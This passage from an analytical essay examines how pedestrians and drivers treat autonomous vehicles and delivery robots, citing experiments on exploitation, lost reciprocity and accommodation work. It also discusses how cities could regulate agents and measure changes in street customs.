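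The Trust game is reasonably good evidence that people exploit machines less in Japan than in the United States, but the evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is much weaker. The study also doesn't show that Japanese people treat machines and people alike. Japanese participants returned the favour to the AI ten percentage points less often than to people, and with the two games combined, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size it found.

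Streets differ from these games in ways that could make exploitation either more or less common. The AI's points benefited nobody, but blocking a robotaxi may delay a passenger. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its winnings went to a person. People who block a car also risk being hit, a danger the players didn't face.

Interviews with people who live among driverless cars are less alarming. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025) spoke to residents of American cities where the cars operate. The most common responses were being more cautious around the cars, letting them pass, and waving or gawking at them. Some people took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or recklessly crossing in front of them. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but it evidently wasn't the usual response.

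### Making agents more assertive

A company whose cars keep having to give way could make them more assertive, for example by bringing back the threat that human drivers pose. With the payoffs in the table, the car would have to keep going about 2% of the time even if someone stepped out. Even at the more realistic limit of 1 in 5,000, a fleet with a million such encounters a day would have 200 in which the car was programmed to keep going even if it would hit someone. No company could defend that, and a bluff would stop working once people learned that the cars always braked.

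The acceptable way for an agent to be more assertive is to stop offering to give way when nobody needs it to. It can go promptly when its turn comes, and it can keep a steady speed past someone who is standing well back from the kerb and has no right of way, as long as it still brakes if the person steps out. Waymo's changes after the San Francisco power cut moved in this direction.

Even this has a drawback, mainly for people who are slow to step out. A car that stops for a confident adult who steps out early will drive past someone with a walking frame who hesitates. The close calls in Maxwell's summary involved some of the people most at risk, although the summary doesn't show that assertive settings caused those incidents. A company that makes its cars more assertive should therefore check separately how often they fail to yield to children, older people and wheelchair users.

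### Taking turns with another driver

Agents could also affect how people treat one another. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied a simple version of this with 150 pairs of people. Participants drove small robot cars over the internet from home, watching through a camera on the car. Each pair's cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. In each round, players earned up to $1.50, depending on how fast they reached the far end, and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds. A player could leave the road to let the other car past, but this cut their own speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so the players could take turns giving way.

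In the main experiment, 120 pairs of players each used one of four systems. With manual driving, players got only a warning when the cars came close. With autobraking, the car also stopped once by itself. With autosteering, it swerved off the road by itself at the last moment. The fourth system combined autobraking and autosteering. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which made eight combinations with 15 pairs in each.

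| System | Rounds spent taking turns, without messages | Rounds spent taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Autobraking and autosteering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, one player gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with manual driving, 48.6% with autobraking and 4.7% with autosteering. Players with autosteering mostly drove straight at each other and let both cars swerve. They acted purely in their own interest 79.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% with manual driving, on a measure that weighs players' own gains against what they gave the other person.

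Players with autosteering also communicated less, sending at least one message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for those with manual driving. Because the cars were moving faster, they had often passed each other before a message could arrive, so players both sent and received a message only 5.3% of the time.

A simple payoff calculation explains most of this. Suppose a clear run is worth 2, and swerving reduces that to 1, whether the player or the car does it. With manual driving, two players who both go straight crash and get nothing, so each has to think about what the other will do. With autosteering, a player who goes straight gets 1 if the other also goes straight and 2 if the other swerves, while a player who swerves always gets 1. Going straight is never worse, so players don't need to predict each other. With autobraking, they still do, but they have more time.

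For another 30 pairs, all of whom could send messages, autosteering was switched on or off after five rounds. Players soon gave way much less after it was switched on, but they didn't measurably give way more after it was switched off. Shirado and colleagues suggest that recovery may take time and effort. However, the pairs who started with autosteering had never taken turns, so they had no custom to recover. The result shows only that these 15 pairs didn't develop one in five rounds, which is much weaker evidence of lasting harm.

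Although players with autosteering lost the custom, they reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those who drove manually, crashed less, and earned more than pairs who took turns. Higher earnings didn't make players more satisfied with their partners, but being allowed to go first did. A city that measured only journey times and crashes would therefore see no downside to autosteering.

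*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared real robot cars with virtual ones, using 240 people in 120 pairs. Again, nobody with autosteering took turns. Pairs with messages and no autosteering took turns in 24.7% of rounds with real cars and 17.3% with virtual ones. The real-car figure matches the 2023 paper's, so the two papers may share data, and it would be unwise to count them as independent results.

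All the participants in these experiments were driving, and none met a driverless car. The explanation could also apply to driverless cars, because someone who meets only cars that avoid every collision has little reason to give way to them. The experiments didn't test whether that person would then give way less to other people. Strangers on a street also rarely meet ten times in a row. They mostly return a favour by passing it on to somebody else, and that habit may be harder to break, or harder to rebuild. The claim that agents make people less courteous to one another is still a projection from the laboratory.

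### Making room for robots

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, filmed about 12 hours of video, and did a further week of fieldwork in Tallinn. The robots have six wheels, are about knee-high and weigh about 35 kg. Most people hardly paid attention to them, but many adjusted what they were doing to let them through, which the researchers call accommodation work.

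A window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and cleared a space. The robot seemed to slow down, where a person would probably have hurried through. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. On the same street, a restaurant worker unloading a delivery pulled in a trolley, waited for a robot to pass, and only then put down a traffic cone to protect an open basement door.

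Passers-by also accommodated the robots. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post, and another person twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. Someone interrupted their own journey to press a crossing button for a robot. One pedestrian almost tripped when the robot in front braked suddenly at some markings on the ground.

Each of these adjustments is tiny, but if a robot met 100 people on a delivery and each lost two seconds, together they would lose more than three minutes. The delivery company would never see that lost time. Adjusting is also harder for some people, such as wheelchair users, who can't twist sideways to get past a lamp post.

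Pelikan and colleagues warn that people may accommodate an agent without accepting it. They chose their clips to illustrate what they had noticed, so the clips can't show how often people adjust. The Oslo study suggests that people often do, at least near shuttles that can't steer around them.

*Stopping Aside* (2023) analyses video of a self-driving shuttle being trialled as public transport. Pedestrians, alone or in groups, stepped aside, stopped and let it pass. A display of gratitude often followed. Between people, the one who goes first usually thanks the other, which an empty shuttle can't do in the ordinary way. This could matter because in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, players who exchanged messages were more likely to take turns afterwards. An agent can at least avoid wasting the favour by moving off promptly when people make room and not stopping again halfway.

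### From making room to losing the right to the road

If people keep making room for machines, they could eventually be expected to. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) describes how something like this happened with cars. In American cities in the 1920s, most pedestrians gave up the roadway to cars because they had little practical choice. According to the historian Peter Norton, quoted in the paper, this change of habit helped those who argued that pedestrians didn't belong in the street. People who crossed where they liked came to be called "jaywalkers", and using a horn, once considered rude, became normal.

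Tennant and colleagues expect driving software to change the rules of the road in three ways. It could flatten the layers of rules, which now range from law to official advice to custom. It could harden rules that people now interpret flexibly. And it could make rules the same everywhere, although a habit that works in one city may cause trouble in another. Some supporters of self-driving cars have already argued that pedestrians should behave more predictably, or even carry radio tags so that cars can detect them.

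The history of the car shows that a new machine can change customs this much, but not that agents will. Motor cars were fast and deadly, so people had to get out of their way, whereas most agents stop for people. Operators can also adjust how they use agents to suit the people around them, as when the airport's cleaners preferred to run their robots at night. A city that wants to avoid repeating the history of the car should probably watch for the argument made then, that people should be required to move aside because they already do.

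### When steady yielding would be an improvement

Some existing customs aren't worth protecting. Many pedestrians who have the right of way still give way to cars because they are afraid of being hit. Tennant and colleagues cite studies in which drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups, and others in which drivers of expensive cars yielded less. An agent that yielded to everyone in the same way would be fairer, provided its software detected everyone equally well.

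Even a minority of such agents could help. Suppose half of human drivers yield at a crossing, so that on average one car passes before one stops. If a fifth of the traffic were agents that always yielded, 60% of cars would stop, and the average would fall to about 0.67. On a single-lane road, an agent that stops also holds back the drivers behind it, including those who wouldn't have yielded.

People crossing freely in front of driverless cars could be seen as a success. Millard-Ball accepts this and describes two ways planners could respond, which would lead to very different cities. Planners could protect traffic speeds by removing crossings, putting up fences and punishing jaywalkers, or they could create more streets designed for people on foot.

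The case for steady yielding is persuasive where pedestrians already have priority, because there the agent is only following the law. It is weaker on a main road where they don't, because if people constantly stepped out, they would also delay bus passengers and ambulances. The case also depends on agents yielding reliably, and the Oslo shuttles often failed to yield.

### When custom and law disagree

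Designers have to decide what an agent should do when a local custom breaks a rule. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, says to flash them only to show that you are there. Tennant and colleagues report that 88% of 8,971 people surveyed in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. An agent can copy such a custom, follow the written rule, or follow the rule while the agent's makers ask for it to be changed.

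An agent that copies a local custom is easier for local people to understand. But some customs are illegal, such as the California roll, in which a driver rolls slowly through a stop sign. One driver who does this breaks the law alone, but a company that programs thousands of cars to do it has in effect changed the rule for a whole city without asking anyone. The company may also be penalized, since California adopted rules in 2026 that let police cite the operators of driverless cars.

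Following the written rule is easier to defend in court, but it can stop traffic. Tennant and colleagues mention staff who protest by working to rule, which means doing exactly what their contracts say. This causes disruption because workplaces rely on many things that nobody wrote down. An agent that obeyed every traffic rule could cause similar disruption by accident. Maxwell reports that Los Angeles officials are backing a law to penalise robotaxis that block traffic. If it passes, a company there could be penalised both for breaking traffic rules and for causing a jam by following them.

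Asking for a change takes longest, but it lets other people have a say. In 2019, a group of researchers working with a self-driving company called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, public set of traffic laws and conventions that software can read. It would settle questions such as when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, or drive past a broken traffic light. One benefit Tennant and colleagues see is that the code could make a minimum overtaking distance enforceable for the first time.

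Their main concern is who would write the rules. They say the rules are being discussed in the specialised language of technical standards, which few road users can follow. Companies have an interest in the result. Mobileye, which makes driving software, has published a mathematical model of careful driving that it says captures human common sense. An article from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, suggested that these principles might become formal and enforceable with regulators' support. A human driver who then crashed with one of these cars could be blamed for not driving according to the model.

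The first Highway Code, published in 1931, is a precedent for this. Its architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was also vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, and he argued for tolerance towards speeding drivers and more control over how pedestrians crossed the road. Tennant and colleagues want regulators to set out the public interest early this time, and a more democratic debate about the rules. Engineers would still have to explain what the software can do, but they would not decide alone how pedestrians should behave around cars.

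Until such a process exists, it would be sensible to sort customs by how serious a mistake would be and whom it would affect. An agent can copy a custom where no law covers the situation and a mistake would waste only a few seconds, as when two cars meet in a narrow street. It should follow the written rule where the rule protects people outside the car, as at a pedestrian crossing, even if local drivers ignore it. Where the rule causes trouble, as it may with piggybacking at four-way stops, the company should ask for a public exemption and obey the rule until it gets one. This could take years, but a city could shorten the wait by granting a temporary exemption for one district and publishing the results.

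### How a city could detect erosion

To find out whether agents have changed a custom, a city has to record the custom before the agents arrive. It also has to record it in a similar area without agents, because customs change for other reasons, such as new speed cameras or a hard winter. The city can then compare the changes in the two areas, a method called difference in differences. Shirado and colleagues used this method to measure what happened when autosteering turned on or off.

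The following figures are invented. They show how often human drivers yield to pedestrians at crossings.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with agents | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| Comparison district | 62% | 60% | −2 points |

Yielding fell by six percentage points in the district with agents, but it would probably have fallen by two points without them, so the estimated effect of the agents is a drop of four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the city would need about 4,700 encounters in each district in each period, or nearly 19,000 in all. It would need more if it counted several cars in the same queue. Software could probably do most of the counting from fixed cameras, with people checking a sample.

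The two districts also have to be changing in the same way before the agents arrive, so the city should measure both several times during that period. It should use several pairs of districts if it can, since roadworks could spoil any one pair. Companies may prefer to start in areas with wide, quiet streets, which would make a comparison with the rest of the city misleading. The comparison districts should be far enough away that their drivers don't meet the agents every day.

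Different claims need different counts:

- **Exploitation:** how often people step out in front of agents, compared with human-driven cars at the same speed and distance.
- **Lost courtesy:** how often people yield to one another and give thanks when no agent is involved.
- **Accommodation work:** how often people stop, step aside or help an agent, and whether some groups do it more than others.
- **Drift:** changes in signs, fences, fines and official advice that ask people to behave more predictably around agents.

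A city should decide in advance which changes in custom would count as harm, because the same cameras will record both harmful and welcome changes. Fewer drivers yielding to people on a crossing would clearly be a loss, but most people would welcome it if pedestrians stopped hurrying across when they have the right of way.

When a company suspends its agents in part of a city, researchers can also check whether people go back to their earlier habits, and how quickly. Shirado and colleagues suspected a lasting effect, and this would test for one among people who had a custom to return to.

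Companies already hold some of the evidence, because their agents film many of these encounters, but cities can't count on getting it. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near-misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance, according to Maxwell. A city that can license agents could make access to anonymised records a condition of the licence. Other cities would have to put up their own cameras before the first agents arrive.
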